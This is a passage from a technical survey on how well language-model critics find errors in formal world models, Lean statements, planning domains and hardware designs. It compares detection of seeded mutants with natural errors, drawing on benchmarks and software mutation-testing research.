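GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol were the only models that solved more than half of the pairs. Grok 4.7 identified the fault almost as often but solved only 37 pairs. Across all 13 models, 1,238 answers identified the fault, and 319 of these, about a quarter, still chose the wrong design. In 190 of those 319 cases, the model kept a recommendation that the fault had invalidated. In 102 it rejected a recommendation that was still correct, and in 27 it correctly rejected the recommendation but chose another wrong design.

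In an additional test, the team told three models to read the simulator's code and check it against the description of the system before choosing. This mostly changed which mistakes the models made. GPT-5.6 Sol identified the fault in 166 answers instead of 112. It got 25 more problems right when the recommendation was wrong but 16 fewer when the recommendation was sound, and it solved 40 pairs instead of 30. GPT-5.6 Luna identified the fault in 123 answers instead of 82 but solved only two more pairs. GPT-6.1 Sol, which already read the code without being told to, still solved 65 pairs. The instruction also implies that something is wrong, as the word "flawed" does in the planning study, so it could have made the models more suspicious as well as more thorough.

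A more specific instruction seems to work better. In two small batches of trials, the team asked models to consider whether the limitation affected all designs equally and whether it removed the leading design's advantage. The number of pairs solved rose from 31 to 37 out of 60 in one batch and from 30 to 37 in the other.

A critic's accuracy can also depend on what other materials it is given. With the faulty simulator's code, cost figures and configuration, GPT-5.6 Sol got 48% of the overturned cases right. Adding records of the simulated runs lowered this to 10%, perhaps because the detailed output made the faulty recommendation more convincing. GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell much less, from 93% to 85%. Evaluators should therefore test a critic with the same materials it will have in use, including any output from the verifier.

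How much a critic's poor judgment matters depends on whether someone can correct the fault. If a critic reports that the tank's demand probability should be 0.1 instead of 0.05, an engineer can change the number and rerun the verifier without asking the critic whether the change affects the verdict. If the critic reports that the valve corrodes but nobody knows how fast, the engineer has no corrected model to verify and must judge whether the omission is serious. Relying on a critic that is wrong a quarter of the time could then do harm.

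GPT-6 Astra named all seven faults. Even if these were a random sample of possible faults, that result would be compatible with a recall as low as about 65%. The sample was not random, because Hwang and colleagues chose faults that a reader could detect by comparing the code with the description of the system. The test therefore leaves out errors in the description itself and faulty measurements.

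The test also gives no false-alarm rate for naming faults, because the team classified only answers about faulty simulators. When the simulator was correct, 12 of the 13 models chose the right design at least 97% of the time. Grok 4.7 made 18 errors, and each time it questioned the simulator's measured costs and switched away from a sound recommendation.

### Early checks on natural errors in planning models

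Researchers have also tested critics on planning models whose faults were not seeded. In *TEXT2WORLD*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write planning domains from ordinary-language descriptions. People and a language model then judged separately whether each domain contained an error of meaning, such as an action that unlocks a door without requiring the key. The language model's judgments had 45% recall, 56% precision and 55% accuracy.

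These figures imply that about half of the domains were faulty, and that the critic flagged 45% of the faulty ones and 35% of the sound ones, which is barely better than chance. Hu and colleagues reasonably concluded that language models were unsuitable at the time for grading planning domains.

The 45% can't be compared directly with GLM 5.2's 83%, because the two studies defined recall differently. The gap is therefore not evidence that critics have improved or that natural errors are harder to find. Hu and colleagues asked for a yes or no on each domain, so their recall is the share of faulty domains that the critic flagged. A domain with five errors counted once, and the critic could get credit for flagging it even if its objection was mistaken. In the repair study, recall is the share of individual faults for which a model named the exact edit. That study's prompt also told the model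 that every domain was flawed, which the critic in Hu and colleagues' study had to judge for itself.

The critics differed too, since the 2025 critic had a description to compare with the domain, while the models in the repair study had at most some test plans. More important, the two tests used models from different generations. GPT-4o, which came out in the same year as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found only 38% of the seeded faults when it saw the domain alone. Better models could therefore explain the whole difference, and we would need to run a 2026 model on the 2025 domains to find out.

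A more recent result is also discouraging, though it comes from a very small test on a simpler kind of text. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) studied planning problem files, which list a task's objects, starting state and goal but don't define how actions work. In a manual audit of 24 generated files, the paper's critic rejected four of the seven unfaithful files and eight of the 17 faithful ones, a recall of 57% and a false-alarm rate of 47%. Most of the experiments used GPT-4.1 mini, an inexpensive 2025 model, both to write and to criticize the files, so the audit is weak evidence of how well the best current critics perform.

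False alarms did visible harm in this study. The system returned rejected files to the language model for correction. In one set of 60 problems, 67% of the first drafts matched the reference file, but only 57% of the final versions did. The critic probably caused much of this drop, because a correct file should usually pass the automatic checks.

### Reviews of formal statements

Larger tests exist for mathematical statements in Lean. Reviewing these statements is similar to reviewing a formal world model, because the reviewer has to decide whether each statement means what its author intended.

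In *ProofPatch*, Che, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,527 formal statements, each labeled as faithful or unfaithful to an informal version. Most are AI translations of textbook exercises, so most of the errors are natural rather than seeded. The critic, an open-weight model called Qwen3.5-122B, caught 87.2% of the unfaithful statements, and 84.5% of its verdicts were correct overall. The published counts imply that it wrongly flagged about 20% of the faithful statements.

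The critic did much worse on harder, graduate-level statements. It flagged 78 of 143, but only 40 of the 78 were unfaithful, so a project that relied on it would spend about half of its review time on faithful ones. World models of specialized machinery may be closer to the graduate-level statements than to the exercises, because few people write about any particular machine.

Che and colleagues also used Lean itself to check statements, with a tool that looks for counterexamples and contradictory assumptions. It flagged 47 statements, 45 of which were unfaithful. Those 45 were only about 5% of all the unfaithful statements, and counting unnecessary assumptions as well raised the share to only 8%. The rest were true and consistent but about the wrong thing. The tank model would likewise still be consistent if its demand probability were half the correct value, so automatic checks of this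 kind would miss the error.

Mechanical checks are more useful when the subject allows calculation. In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) translated formulas from a standard reference work on mathematical functions into Lean. They combined two reviews by language models with a numerical check, which evaluates both sides of a formula at sample points, and a check for vacuous statements, which are true for a trivial reason. They compared this combination with single reviews on 471 statements, 289 of which were incorrect.

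| Reviewer | Incorrect statements flagged | Correct statements flagged | Accepted statements that are incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 17.6% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75% | 12.1% | 31.0% |
| Combined method | 98% | 45.1% | 4.8% |

The combined method let through only five of the 289 errors, but it also flagged nearly half of the correct statements. Mei and Douglas accept this because AI agents deal with many of the false alarms. They treat the last column as the main result because it shows how far a user can trust a statement that has passed. That figure depends heavily on the share of statements in the test that are incorrect. If only 10% had been incorrect, GPT-5.5 would have let through far fewer errors, and its figure would have been about 1.3% instead of 15.7%. Recall is easier to carry over from one project to another.

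One of the mechanical checks, the vacuity check, caught an error that every language-model review missed. A theorem about the zeros of a function assumed they were listed in order of their real parts, although the source orders them by absolute value. No list in order of real parts exists, so the theorem's assumptions contradicted each other, and any conclusion can be proved from contradictory assumptions. The check replaced the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary one and found that the proof still worked. The same check would be valuable for world models, because contradictory assumptions about a tank would let a prover establish that it never overflows.

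On a set of graduate-level problems, the numerical check flagged 41 statements that the dataset labeled correct, and expert review found a defect in every one. Most of the defects were in the informal source, and the Lean versions reproduced them faithfully. A critic that only compares a formal text with its source cannot find such errors. The equivalent for a world model is a correct transcription of a wrong data sheet. Checking the model against known equations for the system could expose some of those mistakes.

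### The same critics on seeded and natural errors

No published study appears to have tested the same critics on both seeded and natural faults in a formal world model. Two of the studies on Lean statements allow that comparison for mathematics, though neither was designed for it.

Of the 289 errors that Mei and Douglas used, 160 were deliberate mutations and 129 arose in their own formalization work or in the reference book. In *FormalRx*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 insert 28 types of error into correct statements. They tested the same critics on these errors and on two collections of natural errors.

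| Study | Critic | Recall on seeded errors | Recall on natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mei and Douglas | GPT-5.5 | 97% | 82% |
| Mei and Douglas | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 53% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 90% | 87% and 62% |
| Wang and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85% | 49% and 30% |

The gap in the first study is partly due to how the natural errors were found. The mechanical checks had found 76 of the 129, so the collection probably contains too many errors that language models miss. Of the 24 past errors and misprints from outside the project's error log, GPT-5.5 found 21 (88%) and Opus 4.6 found 14 (58%). GPT-5.5's recall on these is fairly close to its 97% on mutations, but Opus 4.6's is still low. The sample is small, but Opus 4.6 found the mutations easier to detect even though they imitated mechanisms behind real past errors.

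In the second study, all seven general-purpose frontier models had lower recall on both natural collections than on the seeded errors. The mix of correct and incorrect statements differed between the tests, but this shouldn't affect recall directly, since a critic judges each statement separately. Differences in subject and difficulty could explain part of the gap. Wrong labels could too, especially in the second natural collection, whose source data has known quality problems.

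Even so, the gap varied so much between critics that a seeded test could lead a project to choose the wrong one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a slightly better F1 score than GPT-5.2 on the seeded errors, 0.88 against 0.86, because it raised fewer false alarms. But on the first natural collection, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 51% of the errors, while GPT-5.2 missed 13%.

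## Whether critics find natural errors as often as seeded ones

AI critics seem to miss natural errors more often than the simple mutants that evaluators usually seed. In the closest comparison so far, twelve language models reviewed the same 42 hardware designs. They missed the natural bug in 28 of 504 reviews and the mutant in 9 of 504. Older research on software tests is more mixed, and in one well-known experiment the seeded faults were harder to detect than the real ones.

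### Two assumptions behind mutants

The case for mutants starts from the competent-programmer hypothesis, that programmers write nearly correct code. If so, a typical real fault is a small departure from a correct version, much like a mutant. The competent-specifier hypothesis is the same assumption applied to specifications.

Some real faults are larger, and the case for using mutants to represent them depends on the coupling effect. In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), Just, Jalali and colleagues call a complex fault coupled to a set of simple faults if a test that detects all the simple ones also detects the complex one. If most complex faults are coupled to mutants, a test suite that detects nearly all the mutants should also detect most of the complex faults.

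Neither assumption is safe when the author of a model misunderstands the domain. Suppose the tank's inlet valve stays open when the power fails, but the engineer believes that a spring closes it. The engineer then gives power failures the wrong effect in the model, writes a comment that the spring makes them harmless, and leaves them out of the overflow calculation. Correcting the model would require changing all three passages rather than making one small edit. The passages are also consistent with one another, whereas a mutation usually makes one line inconsistent with the rest.

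The coupling effect fails here because it depends on the tests having the right expected results. The engineer's own tests would check that the valve closes when the power fails, so they could kill every mutant and still miss the error. They would even kill a mutant in which a power failure leaves the valve open, although that mutant describes the real valve correctly.

A critic does not depend on the engineer's tests, but one that finds every simple fault may still miss complex ones. It may spot a wrong number by comparing two lines, but to find the error about the spring, it has to know something about this type of valve or read its data sheet.

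### What software tests have shown

*Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, Briand and Labiche, 2005) compared mutants with real faults and with faults seeded by hand. The real faults were 38 that had been corrected during the testing and use of Space, a program of about 5,900 lines developed at the European Space Agency. Ten people had written the hand-seeded faults, which were meant to be realistic, for seven much smaller programs known as the Siemens suite. For each program, Andrews and colleagues drew 5,000 random test suites of 100 tests each and recorded the share of mutants and the share of faults that each suite detected.

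On the Space program, the average test suite detected 75% of the mutants and 77% of the real faults. On the Siemens programs, test suites detected on average 90–99% of the mutants but only 63–93% of the hand-seeded faults. Andrews and colleagues concluded that mutants resemble real faults and that hand-seeded faults are harder to detect.

They qualify the second conclusion themselves. The creators of the Siemens suite had discarded about 38% of the original faults because 350 or more of their tests detected them, and another 18% because they were too hard to detect. The remaining faults may therefore be difficult because of this filtering, not because people wrote them. The first conclusion rests on a single program, Space. Just and colleagues report that Namin and Kakarla later studied Space with a different mutation tool and found only a weak correlation between detecting mutants and detecting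 real faults.

Just and colleagues used far more evidence, 357 faults that developers had fixed in five open-source Java programs. For each fault, they compared the developers' tests with and without a test that exposes it. They counted the fault as coupled to mutants if adding that test also detected a mutant that the other tests had missed. 73% of the faults were coupled.

They examined the other 95 faults by hand. Stronger versions of existing operators would have covered 25 of them, for example by swapping two arguments of a function call. New operators would have covered another seven. For the remaining 63, about 17% of all faults, they saw no suitable operator. Of these, 37 were wrong algorithms that developers had to modify or rewrite. The rest included special-case code that should not have been there, calls to a similar but wrong function, and numerical problems such as overflow.

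A wrong algorithm is the item in that list most like a modeler's misunderstanding. The 17% does not measure how many modeling errors mutants would fail to represent, though, because the study included only faults that developers had noticed and could expose with a test. Coupling is also a weak requirement, since a fault needs to be coupled to only one mutant. When the added test ran no new code, it killed only about two additional mutants on average. Estimating a critic's recall has a much stronger requirement, that the seeded faults be about as easy to find, on average, as natural ones.

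Just and colleagues also found that test suites that detect more mutants tend to detect more real faults. *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (Papadakis, Shin and colleagues, 2018) showed that differences in suite size largely explain this correlation. Larger suites detect more of both, so the two would rise together even if mutants had little to do with real faults. Papadakis and colleagues drew thousands of random test suites for five Java and four C programs with real faults. When the suites differed in size, most correlations between the share of mutants detected and detection of the real fault were between 0.35 and 0.75. Among suites of equal size, the correlations fell to between about 0.05 and 0.20.

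One reason was that few mutants behaved like the real fault. Papadakis and colleagues scored each mutant's similarity to the fault from 0 to 1 by comparing which tests detected each. Only about 1% of mutants scored above 0.5, although half of the faults had at least one mutant that scored 0.9 or more. Mutants were still useful for improving tests. Among test suites of the same size, the 10% that detected the most mutants also detected the real faults more often than average, by 11 percentage points for the Java programs and 46 for the C programs.

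A similar effect is likely with critics, because a strong language model finds more errors of every kind than a weak one. Seeded and natural recall will therefore probably correlate across a wide range of models. That correlation could hide how little seeded recall helps in comparing the natural recall of two critics of similar ability, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the Lean statements.

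The widest gap between detection rates for seeded and natural faults comes from fuzzers, which run software on huge numbers of generated inputs to detect crashes. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2021) ran eight fuzzers for a total of more than 80 years of processor time. The fuzzers found 828 of 978 bugs injected into 16 programs. The same programs also contained at least 50 publicly reported natural bugs, and the fuzzers found none of them.

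The zero exaggerates the difference, because most of the 50 natural bugs were unlikely to cause a recognizable crash without a memory checker, which the team had not switched on. In one program, 17 bugs also required command-line options that the experiment did not use. But the injected bugs were easier to reach too. LAVA, the tool that injected most of them, runs the program on a sample input and places bugs along the path the program takes, so it can confirm that some input triggers each bug. In the three programs with known natural bugs, 172 of the 204 injected bugs were at most one step from code that the fuzzers typically reached within an hour. In one of these programs, the fuzzers would have had to get through at least two more functions to trigger either of two natural bugs. Fuzzers had already been searching that program for years, so the easy natural bugs were probably gone.

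An evaluator of world models could introduce the same bias by keeping only the mutants that are easy to prove faulty. If the search for differences stops after 100 steps, as it did for the car alarm, and the evaluator discards every undecided mutant, the test will contain no faults whose effects take longer to appear.

### Twelve critics on the same hardware designs

All four of these studies measured whether running a program exposes a fault. A critic reads the text instead, so names, comments and style can matter as much as behavior. A reversed comparison might look wrong at a glance even if it affects only one input in a million, while a program that an AI system wrote from scratch might read well and still fail on most inputs. The software studies show that seeded faults can be easier or harder to find than natural ones, but we can't predict from them which will be true for a critic.

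*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested critics directly on Verilog, a language for describing hardware. A Verilog module defines how a circuit's outputs and stored values respond to its inputs, so reviewing one resembles reviewing a small formal world model. The November 2026 benchmark contains 114 designs. Each has a description of what the circuit should do, a correct module that passes a simulation test, and a buggy module that fails it. AI code generators produced 97 of the bugs while trying to write correct modules, so these are natural errors. Engineers seeded the other 17 by hand. The critic saw the description and one module, and had to judge without tools whether the module was correct and give a short reason.

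For 42 of the designs, the benchmark also has a mutant, which is the correct module with one small change, such as a swapped operator or a number off by one. Mahmud had all twelve models review both the natural bug and the mutant, for 504 reviews of each. The table shows six of the models.

| Critic | Natural bugs missed (of 42) | Mutants missed (of 42) | Correct modules rejected (of 114) | Bugs flagged for the right reason (of 114) |
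|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 0 | 5% | 99% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 | 0 | 2% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 1 | 13% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 1 | 29% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 | 1 | 59% | 90% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9 | 4 | 41% | 41% |
| All twelve models | 28 of 504 | 9 of 504 | 24% | 90% |

Ten of the twelve models missed more natural bugs than mutants. GPT-4.1 missed one of each, and Gemini 3.8 Flash missed a mutant but no natural bug. Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest critic, accounts for about a third of the missed natural bugs, but the gap remains without it, with miss rates of 4.1% for natural bugs and 1.1% for mutants.

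The critics also rejected the correct versions of the 42 designs about equally often in both tests, in 22% of reviews in one and 21% in the other. So the lower miss rate on mutants wasn't due to a greater general tendency to reject designs.

Mahmud calculated that a difference this large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. That calculation treats the 504 pairs of reviews as independent, although they concern only 42 designs. If a few hard designs caused most of the 28 misses, the evidence is weaker than it looks. No single model showed a statistically significant difference in accuracy between the two tests. The direction of the difference is fairly convincing because it appeared in so many models, but the three-to-one ratio is a rough estimate.

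Mahmud suggests that mutants are easier to find because each changes a single visible detail, while an AI-written bug is part of code that was generated to look right. Mutants may also be easier because the correct modules come from a public benchmark, so the models may have seen them in training. A mutant is a nearly exact copy of such a module, so a critic could notice where it departs from the familiar text, which it couldn't do with a buggy module written from scratch. Critics wouldn't have this advantage with a newly written world model, so mutants might be harder to find there than they were here.

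False alarms were a bigger problem than misses. Across all 114 designs, the critics rejected 325 correct modules and missed 59 bugs. Eleven of the twelve critics missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but the share of correct modules they rejected ranged from 2% to 59%. Some critics misapplied Verilog's rules, and others added timing or style requirements that weren't in the description. GPT-4.1's low miss rate is unimpressive because it rejected most of the modules it reviewed.

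Mahmud reduced these false alarms by asking for a trace of the circuit's behavior before the verdict, but the models then missed more faults. GPT-4.1 rejected 19% of correct modules instead of 59%, while its miss rate rose from 1.8% to 8.8%. GPT-4.1 mini's miss rate rose from 2.6% to 14%. Recall therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, so an evaluator should use the same prompt for seeded faults and for real reviews.

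### Wrong labels and wrong reasons

The benchmark originally had 120 designs. Mahmud examined modules that had narrowly failed the simulation test and found six whose logic was sound. They had failed because of simulator quirks, such as how it handles explicit delays or the first instant of a run. Critics that called these modules correct were right, but their answers counted as misses under the original labels. The six designs accounted for 59 of the 118 apparent misses. Removing them lowered the miss rate from 8.2% to 4.3%.

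Most models seemed to miss 30–50% of the bugs from one specially trained code generator, but all of those apparent misses came from three mislabeled modules. For another design, all twelve critics rejected the module labeled correct, which passes the simulation test but contradicts the written description. The benchmark counts these rejections as twelve false alarms, although the critics had detected a real discrepancy.

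Wrong labels can especially distort comparisons between natural and seeded errors. The evaluator knows exactly what changed in a mutant, but has to infer a natural error from a test result or a person's judgment. If some items labeled as natural errors are actually correct, critics will seem to miss more natural errors than they do. Mahmud's audit makes wrong labels a less likely explanation for the 42 designs, though a formal equivalence check would give stronger evidence than simulation.

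Mahmud also checked whether critics that correctly called a module buggy had found the actual bug. Two language models judged the explanations for all 1,309 correct detections, and a third settled disagreements. A person then checked the 50 explanations that the judges had marked as false claims and confirmed 48. In 94% of cases, the critic had identified the real defect. In one exception, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both flagged a module whose reset worked at the wrong time, but they objected to legal syntax and never mentioned the reset.

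If only correct explanations count as hits, average recall over the 114 designs falls from 95.7% to 90.2%, and the miss rate more than doubles. Llama 3.3 70B's recall falls from 74% to 41%. The audit did not cover the mutants, so the comparison of 28 misses with 9 uses the looser rule, which does not require a correct explanation. The gap could be larger or smaller under the stricter rule.

### Why four percentage points matter

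The critics missed 28 natural bugs (5.6%) and 9 seeded ones (1.8%), so they missed natural bugs about three times as often. The recalls, 94.4% and 98.2%, are similar enough for many purposes, but someone who relies on a safety proof cares about the errors that remain, so the miss rates matter more.

Suppose a world model contains ten errors and a critic finds each one independently with probability r. The chance that at least one error escapes is 1 − r^10. With the recall measured on mutants, this is

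1 − 0.982^10 ≈ 17%,

and with the recall measured on natural bugs, it is

1 − 0.944^10 ≈ 44%.

A team that used the first figure would expect the critic to find every error in the model about five times in six. With the second, the team would expect this only slightly more than half the time. At 90.2%, the average recall when explanations have to be correct, the critic would miss at least one error 64% of the time.

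The same difference affects Mills's estimate of the errors that remain. If a critic with recall r has found n natural errors, the estimated number left is n × (1 − r) / r. For every 100 errors found, the estimate is 1.8 with the recall from mutants and 5.9 with the recall from natural bugs.

As critics improve, their recall on both seeded and natural errors approaches 100%, so the gap shrinks in percentage points even if they still miss natural errors three times as often. Comparing miss rates avoids this problem, but measuring small miss rates takes a lot of data. An evaluator would need about 380 independent faults of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between miss rates of 1.8% and 5.6%. Few projects have that many confirmed natural errors, and errors in the same model are rarely independent.

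### Surface traces of seeding

A critic may find a seeded fault because the seeding left a visible mark. Bundt and colleagues give the examples of obviously machine-generated variable names and injected code that doesn't fit the rest of the program. In a planning domain, deleting a precondition may leave a condition that the domain declares but never uses. In the tank model, the mutant may contain 0.0500 where the author always wrote two decimal places. A critic that notices such a mark gets credit without understanding the system being modeled, and it would not find natural errors the same way.

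In the fuzzing experiment, a trace left by seeding made the injected bugs much easier to find. Many of LAVA's bugs trigger when part of the input equals a particular number, and that number appears in the program's code. Bundt and colleagues extracted the constants from each program and gave the list to a fuzzer called AFL. AFL found 15 of 861 injected bugs without the list and 655 with it. The list helped mainly because of how LAVA builds its bugs, so AFL's improvement is weak evidence of how many natural bugs it would find.

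Critics can fairly use some inconsistencies to find seeded errors. People often change a number and forget to update the comment beside it, so checking for this mismatch also works on natural errors. Seeding distorts a test when it leaves marks that ordinary mistakes don't.

An evaluator can look for these marks by training a classifier, a program that sorts texts into groups, to tell seeded faults from natural ones. Both groups should consist of faulty models, because a classifier that compared seeded models with correct ones could succeed by finding the faults instead of the marks. The evaluator trains it on some of the reference models and tests it on others, so that it can't succeed by memorizing a model's text. With equal numbers of both kinds, guessing gives 50% accuracy. On 200 test items, accuracy above about 57% would be hard to explain by luck.

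High classifier accuracy shows that the two groups differ, but the difference may not help the critic. For example, the natural errors might come from models of chemical plants and the seeded ones from models of water tanks. The evaluator can check this by comparing the critic's recall on the seeded faults that the classifier most confidently labels as seeded with its recall on those the classifier mistakes for natural. If the critic finds 98% of the first group and 82% of the second, its overall recall of 90% is probably too high an estimate for natural errors. Low classifier accuracy is reassuring only if the classifier is at least as capable as the critic, since a simple classifier may miss differences that a large language model would detect.

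This method needs a collection of natural errors, which many projects lack. Equivalent mutants, which are edited in the same way as seeded faults but contain no error, are a partial substitute. If a critic objects to 15% of them but only 5% of unedited copies, it is probably reacting to traces of the editing.

Some signs that a fault was seeded are easy to remove. The evaluator can run every text through the same formatter and strip out comments that the fault-writing prompt produced, as Foster and colleagues did at Meta. A language model could also rewrite each mutant in a uniform style, but the evaluator would have to check that the rewrite hadn't repaired the fault or added another. To disguise a line that contradicts the rest of the model, the evaluator also has to change the related lines, as an engineer with a mistaken belief about the valve would have done.

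### How faults are made decides the direction of the bias

Seeded recall overestimates recall on natural errors when the seeded faults are easier to find, and underestimates it when they are harder. Either can happen, even within one set of mutants. In 600 reviews of Mahmud's full set of 50 mutants, the critics missed ten mutants.

| Change | Missed | Reviews | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the two outcomes of a condition | 6 | 120 | 5.0% |
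| Reverse the polarity of a reset signal | 1 | 24 | 4.2% |
| Change a number by one | 1 | 36 | 2.8% |
| Flip an equality test | 1 | 120 | 0.8% |
| Replace an operator | 1 | 168 | 0.6% |
| Swap a logical operator | 0 | 132 | 0% |

The miss rate for swapped outcomes is close to the 5.6% for natural bugs. An evaluator who used only that operator would have concluded that mutants are about as hard to find as natural bugs, while one who used only the last three would have found a much larger gap. The counts are small, and one or two difficult designs could account for the six misses. Still, the results show that the choice of operators can matter as much as the choice between mutants and natural bugs.

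Selecting faults after they are made can reverse the bias. The creators of the Siemens suite did this by discarding faults that many tests detected. McAleese and colleagues got a similar effect by asking contractors for bugs that an AI critic would sometimes miss. Andrews and colleagues point out that researchers could also discard easily detected mutants, with the advantage that others could repeat the procedure exactly. An evaluator of critics could drop every mutant that a weaker model finds. The remaining faults would be harder to find, but not necessarily for the same reasons as natural errors.

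Information about past bugs can make seeded faults more like natural ones. *IBIR* (Khanfir, Koyuncu and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that takes a bug report, finds the code that best matches its wording, and applies common bug fixes there in reverse. The researchers tried to imitate 157 real bugs by injecting 100 faults for each. In 36% of cases, at least one injected fault was coupled to the real bug, compared with less than 1% for the same number of ordinary mutants. Coupled here means that only tests that detected the real bug could detect the injected fault, which is a stricter definition than Just and colleagues used. Some of the improvement probably came from putting the faults in the right part of the program, since the ordinary mutants could be anywhere. For a world model, an incident report from a similar plant might serve as the bug report.

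The direction of the bias also depends on which natural errors an evaluator uses for comparison. Most of Mahmud's natural bugs came from Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of code generators that was already old by 2026. Stronger AI authors probably make fewer obvious mistakes, and a world model that has been through several reviews no longer has most of the errors that reviewers find easily. For such a model, even the 5.6% miss rate may be too low.

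## Natural errors that seeding leaves out, and how estimates can be adjusted

Small edits to a reference model imitate slips, but AI-written models also contain many errors of other kinds. Some models leave out part of the environment, and others rest on a false belief that affects the whole description. If such errors are common and critics usually miss them, a critic that finds about 80% of the faults in a typical seeded set may find only about 55% of natural errors. An evaluator can correct the estimate by seeding these kinds of error where possible. For kinds that can't be seeded, the evaluator can only work out how wrong the estimate might be.

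### What goes wrong in AI-written models

The errors left in an AI-written model after testing differ from those in its first draft. *Agent2World* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which AI agents research an environment, write a world model of it, and then test and correct the model. The team classified the errors by hand at each stage for 18 simulated environments. The table gives the number of environments with each type of error.

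| Type of error | First draft | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function takes the wrong inputs | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Data in the wrong format | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong dynamics or reward | 2 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Results vary under fixed conditions | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Setup contradicts the description | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Broken internal rule | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Wrong inputs and formats made up 9 of the 15 errors in the first drafts but only 1 of the 5 at the end. Errors in the dynamics (how the environment changes) rose from 2 to 8 after the first round, probably because testers can't judge the behavior of a program that doesn't run properly. An evaluator who copied the mix of errors in first drafts would therefore seed mostly mistakes that testing removes before a critic sees the model.

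More errors probably remained than the final five. In the 12 environments where actions vary continuously, the finished models' predictions were right only 36% of the time on average, so at most four of the 12 models could have predicted everything correctly. Tiny numerical differences may explain some of the wrong predictions, but probably not all of them.

In *Specula*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026) had AI agents model 48 real software systems in TLA+, a language for describing how a system's state can change. In their experience, AI-written models often leave out important behavior and allow states that the real system never reaches. The agents had to repair their models of all 48 systems. Of the mistakes the main checking process caught, 60.5% were in the models, 17.3% in the properties the systems should satisfy, and 22.2% in the code that recorded the systems' behavior.

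Replaying recorded runs exposes behavior that a model leaves out, but finding states that it shouldn't allow took a second check, against known properties. In one case, an agent changed its model of the data store Kudu to reproduce a recorded run. The new version let a server overwrite the end of its log whenever a message arrived, so a delayed message could erase entries that the real software protects. The model passed the replay, and only the property check caught the error.

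Cheng and colleagues could run the software whenever they needed another recording, and they still warn that they may have missed some gaps. The tank's operator can't collect many recordings of power failures on demand.

Omissions also turn up in formal mathematics. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audits five collections of Lean statements used to test AI provers and distinguishes omissions from mistranslations. An omission leaves out something the informal problem requires, such as the condition that a vector space is finite-dimensional, and the repair is to add it. A mistranslation includes the content but states it incorrectly, for example by writing division where the problem says that one number divides another.

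The audit's automatic checkers reported 4,833 possible defects in about 10,000 statements and proved 398 of them. These totals count some problems several times, because the audit included copies and revised versions of the same collections. They also don't show which errors are most common, because the mix of reports mostly depends on what the checkers are designed to detect. Roughly 70% of the reports concern arithmetic hazards such as division by zero, which Lean evaluates as zero, and half of the 398 were unproved axioms in a single collection. A checker for arithmetic hazards can't detect that the words "finite-dimensional" are missing.

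### Five kinds of natural error

For estimating recall, it makes sense to sort natural errors by what a critic would have to know to find them.

| Kind of error | Example in the tank model | What a critic needs to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Local slip | Valve failure probability of 0.001 instead of 0.01 | The rest of the model, or the valve's data sheet |
| Missing variable | No power supply anywhere in the model | Knowledge of what the equipment depends on |
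| Wrong abstraction | Valve is either open or closed, although it can stick halfway | Judgment about which details affect an overflow |
| False independence | Multiplies the failure probabilities of two devices with a common cause of failure | Knowledge of the common cause |
| Shared misconception | Author and critic both believe that the valve closes when the power fails | Evidence from outside both, such as a test of the valve |

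Single edits imitate local slips well and the other four kinds of error poorly. One overlooked fact can also cause several kinds at once. Suppose the tank's operator has to meet a stricter limit of a 1% chance of an overflow in 100 days, and adds a level sensor that shuts off the pump when the valve fails. The valve fails on 1% of demands and the sensor on 2%. The model multiplies these probabilities, which gives a 0.02% chance that both fail on a given demand. With 0.1 demands a day, the computed chance of an overflow in 100 days is 0.2%, so the verifier accepts the design.

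The model omits the power supply that the sensor and the valve share. This supply is down on 0.5% of demands, and neither device works without it. These outages already count toward the 1% and the 2%, so both numbers are correct, and separate records of the two devices would confirm them. But the devices fail together on about 0.51% of demands, and the true chance of an overflow is about 5%. A critic could check every number in the model against the records without finding the error.

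Wrong abstractions are difficult for a different reason. Leaving details out of a model is often right. Specula's agents left the hash function out of their model of a concurrent hash map because none of the properties they were checking depended on it. They kept a small piece of data about each slot because it affected whether entries could get lost. A critic therefore has to work out which simplifications affect the specification.

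Misconceptions can survive several corrections. One of Specula's agents assumed that the two gateways of a network link could never both be on standby. It needed four revisions to fix this, because each counterexample revealed only one more legitimate situation in which both could be. The agent made progress because the software kept contradicting its assumption. A critic that shares the author's misconception would not object to it, and might even report the correct version as an error.

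*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models' errors are correlated, especially among accurate models and models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. These results suggest choosing a critic from another developer, which helped somewhat in Song's tests. But in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), AI judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. None of this work measures shared misunderstandings of machinery, but changing the developer is clearly not a dependable way to avoid shared errors.

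### Seeding an omission

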